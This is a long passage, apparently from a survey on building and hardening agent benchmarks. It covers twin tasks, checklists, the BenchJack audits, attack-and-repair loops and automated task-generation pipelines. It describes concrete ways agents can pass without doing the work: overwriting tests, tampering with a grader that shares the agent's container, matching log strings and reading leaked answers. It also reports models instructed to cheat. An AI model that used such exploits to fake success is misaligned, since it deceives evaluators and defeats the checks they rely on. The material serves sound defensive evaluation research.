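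A twin task deals with both. The designer copies the task and changes one fact in the database so that the request should be granted. For example, Emma Kim's ticket is non-refundable in the original and refundable in the copy. The agent passes the pair only if it refuses in the original and cancels in the copy. An agent that stays silent, always refuses or always agrees fails the pair. An agent that chooses between refusing and cancelling by coin toss passes a quarter of the time.

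The customer's words have to be identical in both copies, including anything the simulated customer might reveal when the agent asks. Otherwise the agent could tell the copies apart without looking up the ticket. The same method works for the dinner. The request could become "book dinner for Friday if I'm free", with the evening blocked out in one calendar and open in the other. (Changing a fact so that the right action changes is also the basis of swap tests.)

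Where a twin is impractical, the designer can require the agent to report the fact that rules out the refund, such as the fare type or the booking date. The fact should come from the database, because "our policy doesn't allow it" is easy to guess. The field for it should accept only one value, or the data-dumping agent will pass by listing everything. If the field is a menu of four reasons, a random guess will be right a quarter of the time, and guessing a common reason will be right more often. Every task has to include the tool for refusing, because providing it only when refusal is correct would give away the answer.

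Adding a twin task is a stronger fix than checking the agent's reason for refusing, because it tests whether the agent acts differently when the facts differ. An agent that gives the right reason for refusing one customer might still refuse another who is entitled to a refund.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues present the tau-bench result as part of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of 43 items for people who build or use benchmarks. Ten items concern task validity, including whether the environment is clean before each run and whether the agent can reach the answers. Twenty concern outcome validity and depend on the type of grader. For example, if the grader searches an answer for certain words, one item is whether an agent could pass by listing every possibility. The other 13 concern reporting, and the last of these is to include the results of trivial agents.

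They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. Where they could, they also measured the effect on scores:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | The agent can overwrite the tests in a password-protected archive without the password. | An agent can score 100% without solving anything. |
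| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | The tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout in memory. | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (website tasks) | The grader ignores surplus text, and its model judge makes mistakes. | Up to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | Live websites changed, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser. | 28 points too low on that part, for one agent |

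WebArena's model judge can accept wrong answers. When the right answer to a question about travel time was 63 minutes, it accepted an agent's reply that the two parts of the journey took 45 and 8 minutes, which add up to 53. The judge also accepts an empty reply on tasks that have no valid answer. An agent that does nothing passed 4.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

Nine of the ten benchmarks had not reported results for a trivial agent. The exception was GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, which got credit for reporting a search engine's results.

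The researchers also used the checklist on CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability that some of them had helped build. One attack works by making a database pause, and the grader gave credit whenever the pause command appeared in the log, even if it had never run. That flaw alone raised scores by 32.5%. In trial runs, agents also succeeded suspiciously often at another kind of attack, because they had found a direct route to a server they were supposed to reach only through the website under attack. Overall, using the checklist reduced the overestimate by 33 percentage points.

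A checklist's reliability depends on how thoroughly the benchmark was investigated. Zhu and colleagues gave tau-bench full marks on all ten items for task validity, despite the score a do-nothing agent gets on it. They also gave SWE-bench Verified full marks for secure grading, and WebArena a mark for keeping the answers out of the agent's reach. Both marks look too generous, given the leftover files that can affect SWE-bench Verified's tests and the local files that WebArena's browser could open. Running agents against a benchmark is more reliable than filling in a checklist, which is also the argument for automated audits.

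### Partial-input baselines and what they can miss

The idea is older than agent benchmarks. Researchers in language processing call a model that receives only part of the input, and should therefore do badly, a partial-input baseline.

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the second sentence alone in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). It was right about 67% of the time on SNLI, a widely used dataset, compared with about a third for guessing. The people hired to write the sentences had left patterns in them. For instance, they often used words such as "nobody" and "never" when asked for a contradiction.

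Embodied question answering is closer to today's agent tasks. An agent starts somewhere in a simulated house and must find an object to answer a question about it, such as what colour it is. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (Anand, Belilovsky et al., 2018) tested a model that read the question but never saw the house. It did at least as well as the best agents of the time, except when those agents started very close to the object. The instruction-only agent derives directly from this model.

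A high score for a partial-input baseline shows that a dataset has a shortcut, but a low score doesn't rule one out. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes artificial datasets in which a trivial pattern revealed the answer to a model that saw both parts of the input, while a model that saw only one part could only guess. The paper also reports similar patterns in SNLI, among examples that earlier researchers had labelled hard because the second sentence alone was not enough to solve them. Trivial patterns that also used the first sentence solved 15% of these examples.

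The dinner tasks could hide a shortcut in the same way. Suppose half the requests are for Friday and half for Saturday, and the right table is always first on the list for Friday and last for Saturday. An agent that always takes the first table passes half the tasks, and one that sees the request without the list can't name a table. But an agent that uses both the day and the list order passes every task without opening the calendar or knowing anything about the user.

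Trivial agents also miss shortcuts that take persistence to find. None of the four would have made the 400 submissions that revealed the hidden values in the fluid-dynamics task, or noticed that a data generator listed causes before effects. Finding such shortcuts takes a capable agent that is looking for them.

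## Auditing and repairing a benchmark before release

To find shortcuts that trivial agents miss, a designer can give a capable agent the benchmark's code and tell it to score as high as it can without doing any of the tasks. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack to automate this. It guides a coding agent (Claude Code in their experiments) through an audit of the whole benchmark, and a second agent can then patch the flaws. BenchJack found serious flaws in all ten benchmarks it audited. Fixing the flaws was harder than finding them, and whether the fixes worked depended mainly on how well the benchmark separated the agent from the grader.

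### How the audit works

BenchJack first maps how a benchmark run begins, which code does the scoring, where the answers are, and whether a model acts as a judge. It also marks every point where something the agent controls reaches the grader. In the dinner task, for example, the grader might look for a confirmation file that the booking app saves on the phone. If the agent can write to that folder, the file doesn't prove that a booking exists.

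The next step is to scan for the eight flaw classes. BenchJack lists each flaw with its location in the code, its severity and the tasks it affects. Standard code-scanning programs speed up the scan, but they often miss logic errors, such as a grader that checks the wrong thing.

BenchJack then confirms the flaws by writing a program that exploits them and running it on the benchmark. This step is needed because a coding agent can misread code and report a flaw that isn't there. A flaw is much harder to dispute once a program has used it to get a high score without doing any of the work.

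The score is meaningful only if the test is fair, since anyone can get 100% by editing the grader. BenchJack therefore has to start the benchmark through its official entry point without changing the code beforehand. If the benchmark has standard agent software, BenchJack has to use it, with a script in place of the language model. The script may use only information that a model could see and actions that it could take during a run, and it can't rely on the person running the benchmark to make a mistake. BenchJack checks each exploit against these rules and records only the tasks that the exploit passed.

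Two of the audits used questionable methods. In WebArena, the script also answered calls meant for the benchmark's model judge, which no evaluated agent could do, so part of that result is unconvincing. In MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, the exploit downloaded public data, although BenchJack's instructions forbid downloading files to cheat. The flaw is still real, because an agent with internet access could download the same data.

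### One flaw can cover every task

BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any task. It passed all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, all 731 in SWE-bench Pro and all 369 in OSWorld. The exception was AgentBench, where it passed 300 of 903. AgentBench combines several kinds of task, and the main flaw affected only the database questions.

The audits listed 219 flaws. This count is less certain than the scores, because the scan records flaws before they are confirmed and the exploits needed only some of them. It is also a poor guide to how wrong a score can be, because most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. A flaw in a single SWE-bench Verified task can change the score by at most 0.2 percentage points, while a flaw in the shared grader can take it from 0 to 100%. A designer could therefore fix dozens of single-task flaws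 and still have a benchmark that an agent can pass without doing any work.

Isolation failures, where the agent and the grader share an environment, were relatively few but among the most damaging flaws, because a single exploit works on every task without the agent reading any of them. Flaws that affect only individual tasks are still worth fixing, since they can change the ranking of agents with close scores, but flaws that affect every task should be fixed first.

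### A flaw is not proof of an inflated score

Wang and colleagues showed that their exploits work, but did not show that models use them in ordinary runs. They acknowledge that some exploits might be hard for a model to construct. BenchJack can also read the grader's code, which an evaluated agent usually cannot do.

Models find fewer shortcuts when they cannot see the grader's code. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to pass command-line tasks by any shortcut they could find. The models saw the task and its environment but not the grader's code, and they succeeded on 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%). An overlapping team, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), later reported success on 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%) in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. These figures do not measure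 how often agents cheat in normal use, because the researchers told the models to cheat.

A flaw may also have no effect on any score. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) confirmed eight flaws in environments for tool-using agents, such as a tool that ignored part of its input. The researchers replayed ten reference solutions to test two of the flaws, and no result changed. This is weak evidence that the flaws are harmless, because the replay could not have changed the result for one of them. The other flaw appears only when the tool is used in a way that none of the reference solutions used it, though a careless agent might.

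Wang and colleagues argue that designers should look for flaws and fix them before they see any misuse. Monitoring can catch a flaw only after an agent has exploited it, adds overhead to every run, and relies on detectors that several studies have found unreliable. An audit before release can protect all later runs. Wang and colleagues also worry that models trained on flawed tests will learn to cheat and will then cheat on other tasks.

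The argument is strongest for isolation, which is easier to build in at the start than to add after people have published scores. In *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), the team's lead author, Hao Wang, says traditional software development had explicit design stages that many agent benchmarks skip. An audit can't replace checks on real runs, though. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) points out that a scan lists what a benchmark permits, while only the runs show which flaws affected its scores.

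### What happened after one round of patches

Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch each benchmark, then tested it twice. The original exploits now failed almost everywhere. But when BenchJack audited the patched versions and looked for new exploits, it cut the share of tasks it could pass by more than half on only four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Passed before patches | Passed by a new exploit after patches | What remained |
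|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 100% | 6% | Loose text matching on short answers |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% | Credit for declaring a task impossible |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% | Some checks still ran in the agent's environment. |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% | The agent's code could still affect the test log in Python projects. |
| NetArena (network management) | 99% | 69% | The agent's code ran inside the grader's process. |
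| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% | The grader relied on output from the agent's container. |
| SkillsBench (use of coding skills) | 90% | 90% | The agent and the grader shared a container. |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 100% | 95% | The agent and the grader shared a container. |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% | Public data still revealed the answers. |
| FrontierSWE (long programming tasks) | 100% | 100% | The agent and the grader shared a container. |

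The failed patches mostly tried to block particular tricks. The SWE-bench Verified patch banned a list of files that could interfere with the tests, and the next exploit used a file that wasn't on the list. SkillsBench's cleaning step deleted suspicious files below a certain size, and the next exploit used larger ones. Terminal-Bench's patch protected the test results on their way to the grader, but the agent could still control the program that produced them.

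Wang and colleagues concluded that the patches held where the benchmark already had strong isolation, deterministic scoring (the same output always gets the same score) and structured parsing (the grader accepts answers only in a set format). The best single predictor of whether a patch held was whether the grader's data came from a process, account or container outside the agent's control.

This pattern fits the results, but the researchers drew it from the same ten benchmarks that it explains. It also understates what a patch can do. The researchers write that patching code can't restore a missing boundary between agent and grader, but SWE-bench Pro did so well partly because its patch added one. The patch moved the reading of test results out of the agent's container, closed the network and made the workspace read-only. It worked unevenly, though, which the average doesn't show. BenchJack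 could still pass 171 of the 266 tasks based on Python projects (64%), but none of the other 465.

The MLE-bench patch removed the private answers from the agent's container, but an agent could still work them out from the public Kaggle data.

### Three rounds, and what "unhackable" means

Wang and colleagues then ran three rounds of audit and repair on the four benchmarks that had improved most. The share of tasks that BenchJack could pass fell below 10% on all four and reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld. They describe this as a fall from near 100%, which is true of three of the benchmarks, but AgentBench started at 33%. They chose these four because the first round had worked on them, so the result doesn't show that three rounds would fix the other six.

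The BenchJack paper calls the patched WebArena and OSWorld "unhackable", but its experiment showed only that BenchJack found no further exploits with the model and budget it had. A stronger auditor might find some.

A score of zero can also come from a grader that rejects good work. Wang and colleagues did not report testing whether honest solutions still passed, and some of the patches suggest that they should have. One OSWorld patch gives zero on any task whose expected answer comes from the agent's own machine, which stops cheating on those tasks but also prevents an honest agent from passing them.

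Another OSWorld patch dealt with impossible tasks, where the right response is to say that the task can't be done. The agent now gets credit for that response only if it has taken at least three other actions first. This fails an agent that recognizes the problem immediately, but still passes one that waits three times and gives up. Pairing each impossible task with a feasible version, like the twin tasks described earlier, would be a better repair.

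In MLE-bench, the patch required a score above the gold-medal threshold, where an equal score had previously been enough. Wang and colleagues count this as a success because the exploit no longer won a gold medal in one competition. But the threshold there was 1.0, the highest possible score, so an honest agent with perfect predictions could no longer win gold.

### Checking that honest agents can still pass

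Graders can be too strict even before anyone patches them. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit that ran test answers through official graders to find both wrong answers that were accepted and correct answers that were rejected. One model reported flaws from the code, and a second tried to refute each one. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, the graders for 27 of 82 tasks made at least one of these errors. Across all the audited benchmarks, graders were more often too lenient than too strict.

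Zhong and colleagues built a repair process in which one model attacks the grader, a second patches it, and a third tries to solve the task honestly. The patch stays only if the honest attempt passes.

To save time on KernelBench, the researchers used the reference solution for the check instead of the third model. After the final round, attacks and honest attempts both succeeded 0% of the time on the task they evaluated. The patches had blocked a standard way of submitting code, and the check missed this because the reference solution never used it. After the researchers relaxed two of the defences, honest attempts passed 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the model, and attacks still failed.

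On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, with the third model in place, the success rate of attacks fell from 39% to 17%, but the success rate of honest attempts also fell, from 76% to 65%. In one task, the patched grader compared the agent's calculations with a reference and rejected valid solutions that used a slightly different method. Some tasks could not be repaired. One required the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the container the result looked the same as an ordinary deletion.

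Zeng and colleagues developed the method further. They first moved the grader into a separate environment that received only the agent's output. Then they ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair with a fairly weak model. Each patch had to pass a review, accept a collection of known honest solutions, and allow a new honest attempt to succeed. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, tried 102 Terminal-Bench tasks:

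| Version of the benchmark | Honest attempts | Attacks without the grader's code | Attacks with the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 70% | 99% |
| Separate grader only | 94% | 30% | 96% |
| Separate grader and one repair | 94% | 25% | 83% |
| Separate grader and 15 rounds | 91% | 12% | 63% |
| 15 rounds without a separate grader | 91% | 33% | 93% |
| Separate grader and 15 rounds, with no checks on patches | 71% | 8% | 58% |

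These results are better evidence for isolation than the comparison of ten benchmarks, because the tasks stayed the same. They also show that isolation isn't enough, since an attacker who could read the grader's code still succeeded almost every time with isolation alone. Repairs without isolation helped only slightly more. Combining the two lowered the attacker's success rate to 63%. Leaving out the checks on patches lowered it slightly further, but also lost a fifth of honest attempts.

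When given the grader's code, the three stronger models the researchers tested succeeded in 40% to 63% of attacks on the fully repaired tasks. This matters for public benchmarks, whose grading code anyone can read. Repairing one task cost about $1.45 in model calls, although the estimate leaves out some calls.

### Why replaying the old exploit is not enough

Rerunning an old exploit to test a repair can miss other shortcuts, as Luo and colleagues at the data company Scale AI found in one SWE-bench Pro task. A patch removed the protected solution from the project's history, and the recorded shortcut stopped working. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the environment, and one of seven new runs read it. After the researchers deleted the copy, none of the next runs reached the protected material, and one passed legitimately.

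A repair has to remove leaked answers from every place the agent can reach. One task in Agents' Last Exam required the agent to reconstruct a technical description of an industrial robot. Three models had downloaded the finished description from different websites, so blocking one address would not have been enough, and the researchers blocked all external access. Each model then tried the task three more times. Only one of the nine attempts passed, and it solved the task as intended, which showed that the repaired task was much harder but still possible.

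Repairs also have to change something the benchmark uses. Another SWE-bench Pro task named the protected solution in a settings field that the software running the benchmark ignored, so editing that field would have had no effect, even though it would have looked like a repair.

### An order of work for designers

Wang and colleagues turned their findings into the Agent-Eval Checklist, which has 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups. It is shorter than the 43-item checklist from Zhu and colleagues and focuses on security. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested measures similar to those in the Agent-Eval Checklist, including strict answer formats and reduced file access, and describes them as technically straightforward but rare in public benchmarks.

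The evidence on repairs suggests working through the checklist in this order:

1. Separate the grader from the agent (six questions). Copy the agent's output to a clean environment before checking it, and keep answers and grading code out of the agent's reach.
2. Remove access that the task doesn't need (five questions). This includes administrator rights, files on the host computer and most of the internet. If the answers are public, write new tasks.
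3. Use a fixed scoring rule where possible (five questions on model judges). The dinner grader can compare database entries. If a task needs a model judge, mark clearly which text came from the agent and check the verdict against a rule.
4. Accept answers only in a strict format (nine questions on input and scoring). A booking could have separate fields for restaurant, date and time. The grader should never run an answer as code or search it for a matching word.
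5. Treat errors as failures (three questions on grading logic). A crash or a missing result should not earn credit, and neither should an empty answer.
6. Attack the finished benchmark (two questions). Let the attacker read the grader, and start a new attack after every repair.

None of the 30 questions covers whether an honest solution still passes. Designers should also check this after every patch, using several solutions that take different approaches, because a patch can break some honest solutions while a single reference solution still passes.

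Like the two classifications of flaws, the checklist doesn't cover whether a task requires the user's persona or the state of the environment. To cover this, a designer can give the auditor only what the instruction-only agent gets and ask it to find a rule that still books the right table. If one rule works across the benchmark, the tasks need to change, even if the grader is secure.

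## Having agents write tasks and check them

Repairing a finished benchmark is hard, so it helps to write sound tasks from the start, but that takes time too. For a single tool-use task, somebody has to write the request, fill the database, work out the correct actions and confirm that they lead to the target. Several groups now give most of this work to language models, at reported costs from about $2.60 to $114 a task. Their checks are good at finding unsolvable tasks but much worse at finding tasks that an agent could solve without the intended information.

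### The order of construction

People usually start with a story, such as a customer who wants to change a flight, and then work out which tools it takes. Agentic construction often runs the other way. The designer, or a model in that role, chooses the intended solution path, builds a starting state in which the path works, and writes the instruction last. A program then checks the task, an agent attempts it, and the designer revises or rejects it if something is wrong. Each step can stop a different kind of shortcut:

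| Step | Shortcut it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose the solution path | Tasks so alike that one habit passes many of them |
| 2. Build the starting state | A default or an only option that happens to be right |
| 3. Write the instruction | A request that gives away what the agent should look up |
| 4. Check by program | A target that the starting state already meets, or an answer file within reach |
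| 5. Have an agent attempt the task | An unintended route that shows up in the trajectory |
| 6. Revise or reject | Whatever the other steps found |

The instruction is written last so that the writer knows what the environment already records and can leave it out. But a model that has just worked out the answer may put part of it in the request. To avoid this, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) deliberately made the generated instructions in *MCP-Persona* vague. Human reviewers then checked that each of the 173 tasks still matched its intended chain of tools.

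### Sampling the solution first

Keren and colleagues follow this order most closely in TASTE, a method they published in May 2026 and used to extend τ²-Bench. They argue that authors who start with a story keep repeating the same few patterns of tool use. They compare TASTE with tau-Bench Verified, a corrected set of τ²-Bench's tasks, whose 50 airline tasks have only 30 distinct solution sequences.

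TASTE therefore begins with a small statistical model that builds sequences of tools, choosing each tool on the basis of the two before it. The model keeps separate counts for sequences that a language model judged plausible and implausible. A candidate tool *t* gets the weight

weight(*t*) = (*S*⁺(*t*) / *S*⁻(*t*))ᵀ

where *S*⁺ is how often *t* came next in plausible sequences, *S*⁻ is how often it did in implausible ones, and the exponent *T* controls how strongly the counts steer the choice. With *T* at 1, a tool that came next 20% of the time in plausible sequences and 5% in implausible ones has a weight of 4. With the two figures reversed, its weight is a quarter. Changing a reservation straight after cancelling it soon becomes rare. After 3,000 rounds of sampling and judging, 86.7% of the sequences were plausible, compared with 6.7% when tools were picked at random.

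Asking a language model for varied tool sequences would be simpler, but it produced less variety than TASTE in a test by Keren and colleagues. When they asked GPT-6 Luna for 100 airline sequences, 56 were distinct, compared with 68 of 100 from TASTE, and the model reused short runs of tools far more. They did not check how many sequences in either set were plausible.

Next, TASTE draws 2,000 sequences and groups similar ones. It measures similarity by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into another, and some edits count less than others. Replacing a search for direct flights with a search for one-stop flights counts as 0.33, because the tools do nearly the same job, while replacing a tool that reads the database with one that changes it counts as 1. TASTE keeps the most central sequence in each group, which gave 50 sequences for the airline and 114 each for retail and telecom.

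### An attempt with shuffled and masked hints

Gemini-3-Flash turns each sequence into a base task by inventing a customer, writing instructions for the simulated user and creating the database records. The base task is kept simple, with the customer asking for one thing at a time and supplying every detail, so that a failure suggests the task is broken rather than hard. Programs check that the correct calls are complete, refer to existing records and run without error. A language model then looks for conflicts with the company's policy.

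The do-nothing agent could still pass a task that these checks had approved, because none of them compares the target with the starting state. The instructions for judging sequences also allow ones in which the agent only looks things up before refusing a request. A task built on such a sequence would have the same fault as tau-bench's refund task.

In the last check, an agent attempts the task with hints. Keren and colleagues make the hints by shuffling the list of correct calls and removing about 30% of the details from each. A hint might tell the agent to send a travel certificate but leave out the amount, which the agent has to get from the conversation or the database. If the agent had the full list, it could copy the calls without engaging with the customer, and the attempt would prove very little. It might fail a sound task without any hints because the task is difficult. If a task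 fails, the pipeline repairs or regenerates it, and eventually tries another sequence from the same group.

To measure the check's reliability, they ran it on original τ²-Bench tasks that tau-Bench Verified had either left unchanged or substantially corrected. In the airline set, every task that passed was valid, but the check rejected a quarter of the valid tasks. In retail, 97% of the tasks that passed were valid. This slightly overstates the check's reliability, because only 9 of the 86 retail tasks were invalid to begin with. The 97% figure implies that about two of those nine passed, and more would get into the benchmark from a batch with more invalid tasks.

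### Making the task harder without changing the solution

TASTE then makes each base task harder while keeping the correct calls and their details fixed. Gemini-3-Pro plans how the customer could mislead the agent, adds decoy records to the database, and rewrites the customer's instructions. The harder task goes through the policy review and the hinted attempt again. If it keeps failing, the pipeline tries a milder version, and if that fails too, it uses the base task.

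In one airline task, a customer called Liam Cohen wants to move a delayed flight. In the base version, he gives the agent his reservation number. In the hardened version, he tells the agent to find it in his profile, which now has two bookings to the New York area. He also offers a credit card that isn't on file and asks for $150 in compensation instead of $50.

Hardening can therefore close a shortcut as well as make a task more difficult. The base request included the reservation number, but now the agent has to look it up. An agent that picks a booking at random can still end up in the correct state, though, because the customer is instructed to stop it if it starts to change the wrong booking and to name the right one. One of the examples that Keren and colleagues give the rewriting model has a better decoy. If the payment request is for the wrong bill, the customer accepts it and ends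 the call, so the agent fails.

### Results against tau-Bench Verified

The new benchmark, τᶜ-Bench, has 278 tasks and cost $725 to generate. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent passed on tau-Bench Verified and then on τᶜ-Bench, with Gemini-3-Flash as the simulated user:

| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72 → 34 | 88 → 44 | 90 → 55 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 58 → 21 | 79 → 36 | 35 → 27 |
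| GPT-5.2 | 57 → 49 | 92 → 59 | 55 → 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 → 64 | 67 → 54 | 81 → 72 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 49 → 41 | 47 → 47 | 53 → 48 |
| Qwen-32B | 50 → 13 | 48 → 27 | 40 → 38 |

Keren and colleagues also ran five of the agents with GPT-5.2 as the user. Across both sets, scores fell in 31 of 33 comparisons. The researchers checked by hand the 15 tasks that no agent solved and found that all were valid.

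The lower scores have several causes. The new solutions are longer, averaging 11.4 calls for the airline compared with 2.8. Hardening cut success rates in the airline and retail domains by 36% to 55% relative to the base tasks. The choice of simulated user also affects scores, since Gemini-3-Flash passed 56% of the new airline tasks when GPT-5.2 played the customer. These results don't show whether the agents that passed used the intended information.

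### What three other pipelines verify

*STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on the environment and the grader. An authoring agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 starts from a short hint, such as "meal planner with fridge scan", and writes the request, a guide for building the environment, the correct answer and a program that checks it. The tasks run in real applications, including a calendar, email and reminders, and the program inspects what changed there. In one run, an agent failed because it wrote its calendar entries to a file instead of creating them in the calendar. Two models scored 5 to 7 points higher when the researchers let them describe their changes instead of making them.

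A separate agent builds each environment twice to confirm that it comes out the same. It also checks that a program can score the task and that the task contains recognized sources of difficulty, such as conflicting records. No agent attempts the task before it is accepted. To prevent shortcuts, the authoring agent's prompt asks how an agent could cheat and how the task blocks it, and human annotators then review the task after a checklist. The annotators dropped 6 of 46 tasks. The meal-planning task depends on the contents of the fridge, the user's dietary restrictions and the calendar. A reviewer might well notice if a generic five-day plan would pass, but no test run checks for this.

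In *Claw-Anything* (2026), a language model starts with a brief description of a person and develops the persona and the app data together over many rounds. In each round, it adapts an event to the existing persona and data, then updates the persona, the apps and the activity logs. Some events are noise, such as a discarded draft or a deleted note. The model then takes a snapshot and writes a request, a grader and a reference solution for it. The 200 final tasks involve about ten services each and roughly 190,000 words of data and logs. GPT-5.5 passed 34.5% of them.

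One template for these tasks comes close to making a piece of information necessary by design. The calendar suggests that everything is normal, but a chat message reveals a conflict, so an agent that reads only the calendar should make the wrong decision. However, because everything is built up together, the history contains several clues to the same preference. The grader passes any route to the correct outcome, so an agent can miss the record the designer had in mind and still pass by finding the fact elsewhere.

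Before human review, a strong agent carries out each task with access to the reference solution. Keren and colleagues rejected this check as too easy. It confirms that the grader accepts the reference solution, but not that an agent could work out the solution from the request and the data.

*AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looks for shortcuts in what agents do. A model writes a data-analysis task and then attempts it three times without help. A judge reads the trajectories, and the model revises the task for up to ten rounds, until the task has a clear answer and all three attempts fail.

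One task was to count the molecules in a biological sample. Biologists attach a short random tag to each molecule before copying it, so that they can count all its copies as one. In the first version, an agent could get the right answer by counting the distinct tags. The revised data contained reading errors, which make one tag look like several, so the agent had to group similar tags in the raw data. All three attempts still counted the distinct tags and got the wrong answer, which is good evidence that the revision closed that shortcut.

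However, three failures can't also show that the task is solvable, because an error in the answer key would produce them too. The judge is instructed to treat a wrong answer from a cruder method as the agent's failure, not as a sign of ambiguity. Claude Opus 5 later solved 82% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 had written, and GPT-6 Astra solved 94% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the keys are probably right.

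The generated tasks were harder than the human-written tasks they were based on. Average accuracy on tasks written by Claude Opus 4.8 was 22.4 points lower in computational biology and 25.5 points lower in materials science. For tasks written by GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 5.7 and 18.1 points lower, respectively.

| Pipeline | Who attempts the task before release | What the attempt or check can show |
|---|---|---|
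| Keren and colleagues | An agent with shuffled, partly masked hints | An agent can reach the target through the conversation. |
| Liang and colleagues | Nobody | The environment is repeatable and a program can score the task. |
| *Claw-Anything* | An agent with the full reference solution | The reference solution passes the grader. |
| Kim and colleagues | The model that wrote the task, three times without help | The routes it tried no longer work, if all three attempts fail. |

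### A dinner task that passes every check

Suppose a model writes the dinner task by first choosing the solution path: open Friday in the calendar, read the note about the user's diet and budget, search for restaurants, and book the noodle bar at eight. It then fills the booking app, giving the noodle bar a single free table, at eight, so that only one booking is right. The steakhouse has tables at seven and eight, the expensive vegetarian restaurant has one at eight, and the vegetarian café is full. For realism, the model also adds star ratings and gives the noodle bar the highest, 4.8. The instruction is still "book dinner for Friday".

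The draft does well. The correct calls run and create one booking that did not exist at the start, so an agent that does nothing fails. When a program rebuilds the environment, the result is the same. The request mentions neither the diet nor the work call. An agent given hints in shuffled order, one of which says to open the calendar on a certain day without naming it, finds the call and the note and books the right table. An agent given the full solution also passes.

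An agent that sorts the restaurants by rating and books the first one leaves the same database behind, even though it never opens the calendar or the note.

Unaided attempts, as in AutoSciBench, would expose the shortcut only if an agent happened to take it. A careful agent might open the calendar every time, and its trajectories would make the task look sound.

The task can be fixed by giving the steakhouse the best rating and restoring the noodle bar's table at seven, which clashes with the call. An agent that chooses by rating would then book the steakhouse, and finding the right time would again require the calendar. The right restaurant's rank should still vary between tasks, or agents could learn to choose by rank.

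### Solvable does not mean that the information is necessary

The checks missed the shortcut because they were answering a different question. For a task with intended information *I*, the two claims are:

- Solvable: at least one agent can pass the task reliably.
- *I* is necessary: no agent without *I* can pass more often than by chance.

A single run that reaches the target by the intended route shows that at least one agent can do it. It is much harder to show that no agent can reach the target without *I*. A hundred failed attempts don't prove it, because somebody may still think of a shortcut such as sorting by rating. The twin tasks described earlier avoid this problem, because an agent that never sees *I* can't tell the two copies apart, whatever rule it follows.

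TASTE shows how easily a designer can intend a task to require certain actions but check only that it can be completed. The prompt for writing base tasks requires a scenario that the agent can't complete without performing the given actions in exactly the given order. The review prompt covers only whether a competent agent could complete the task, and the grader checks only the final state. In one retail task, the customer asks three times for the list of product categories, and also requests a price calculation and several other look-ups. An agent could skip all of these and pass by completing only the four requests that change the database: two address updates, a new payment method and a cancellation.

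This seems to happen in practice. Keren and colleagues took the shortest successful run for each retail task. These runs averaged 9.2 calls, while the intended solutions averaged 10.7. Skipping a third look at the product list is harmless and arguably sensible, but the grader would also pass an agent that skipped a look-up the task was meant to test.

Task construction therefore needs one more attempt, by an agent given only the instructions, which should fail. The pipelines already have most of the machinery for this, since a system that can hide a hint can also remove access to the calendar. *Claw-Anything* reports that success on a group of tasks fell from 21% to zero without the activity logs, although it ran that experiment to show the value of wider access, not to decide which tasks to keep.

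### When one model family writes, checks and takes the test

In TASTE, Gemini-3-Flash judges the sequences, writes the base tasks and makes the hinted attempts. It is also one of the tested agents, and it plays the customer in half of the experiment. Liang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on tasks it had written, and it came second of 11 models, behind another Claude model. Its rank could reflect bias or simply ability, and the results don't distinguish between the two.

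A pipeline that keeps the tasks its own model can solve may favour that model, because the model's default choices are built into those tasks. Keeping the tasks its own model fails puts that model at a disadvantage, which is one of the problems with selecting tasks that agents fail.

Kim and colleagues provide the clearest evidence, because they ran the whole process with two models. On the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 77.5% and the older GPT-5.5 averaged 69.6%. On the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote, it scored 78.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 84.7%, so anyone who saw only those scores would rank the two models in the wrong order.

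Keren and colleagues compared two models for the hardening step and chose Gemini because its tasks were harder, but they say the effect of the writing and verifying models is not yet established. Their smaller trial on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate apps, separated the roles better. GPT-5.4 wrote the tasks, and the researchers hardened them against a Gemini model and a Claude model. Two DeepSeek models that weren't used to build the tasks still scored 29% and 36% below their base scores, so the added difficulty wasn't limited to the models that were.

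Designers can have one model family write the tasks and another check them, and report the writing family's scores separately. This won't remove habits that most models share, which probably include relying on high star ratings.

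## Evolving tasks and simulated users

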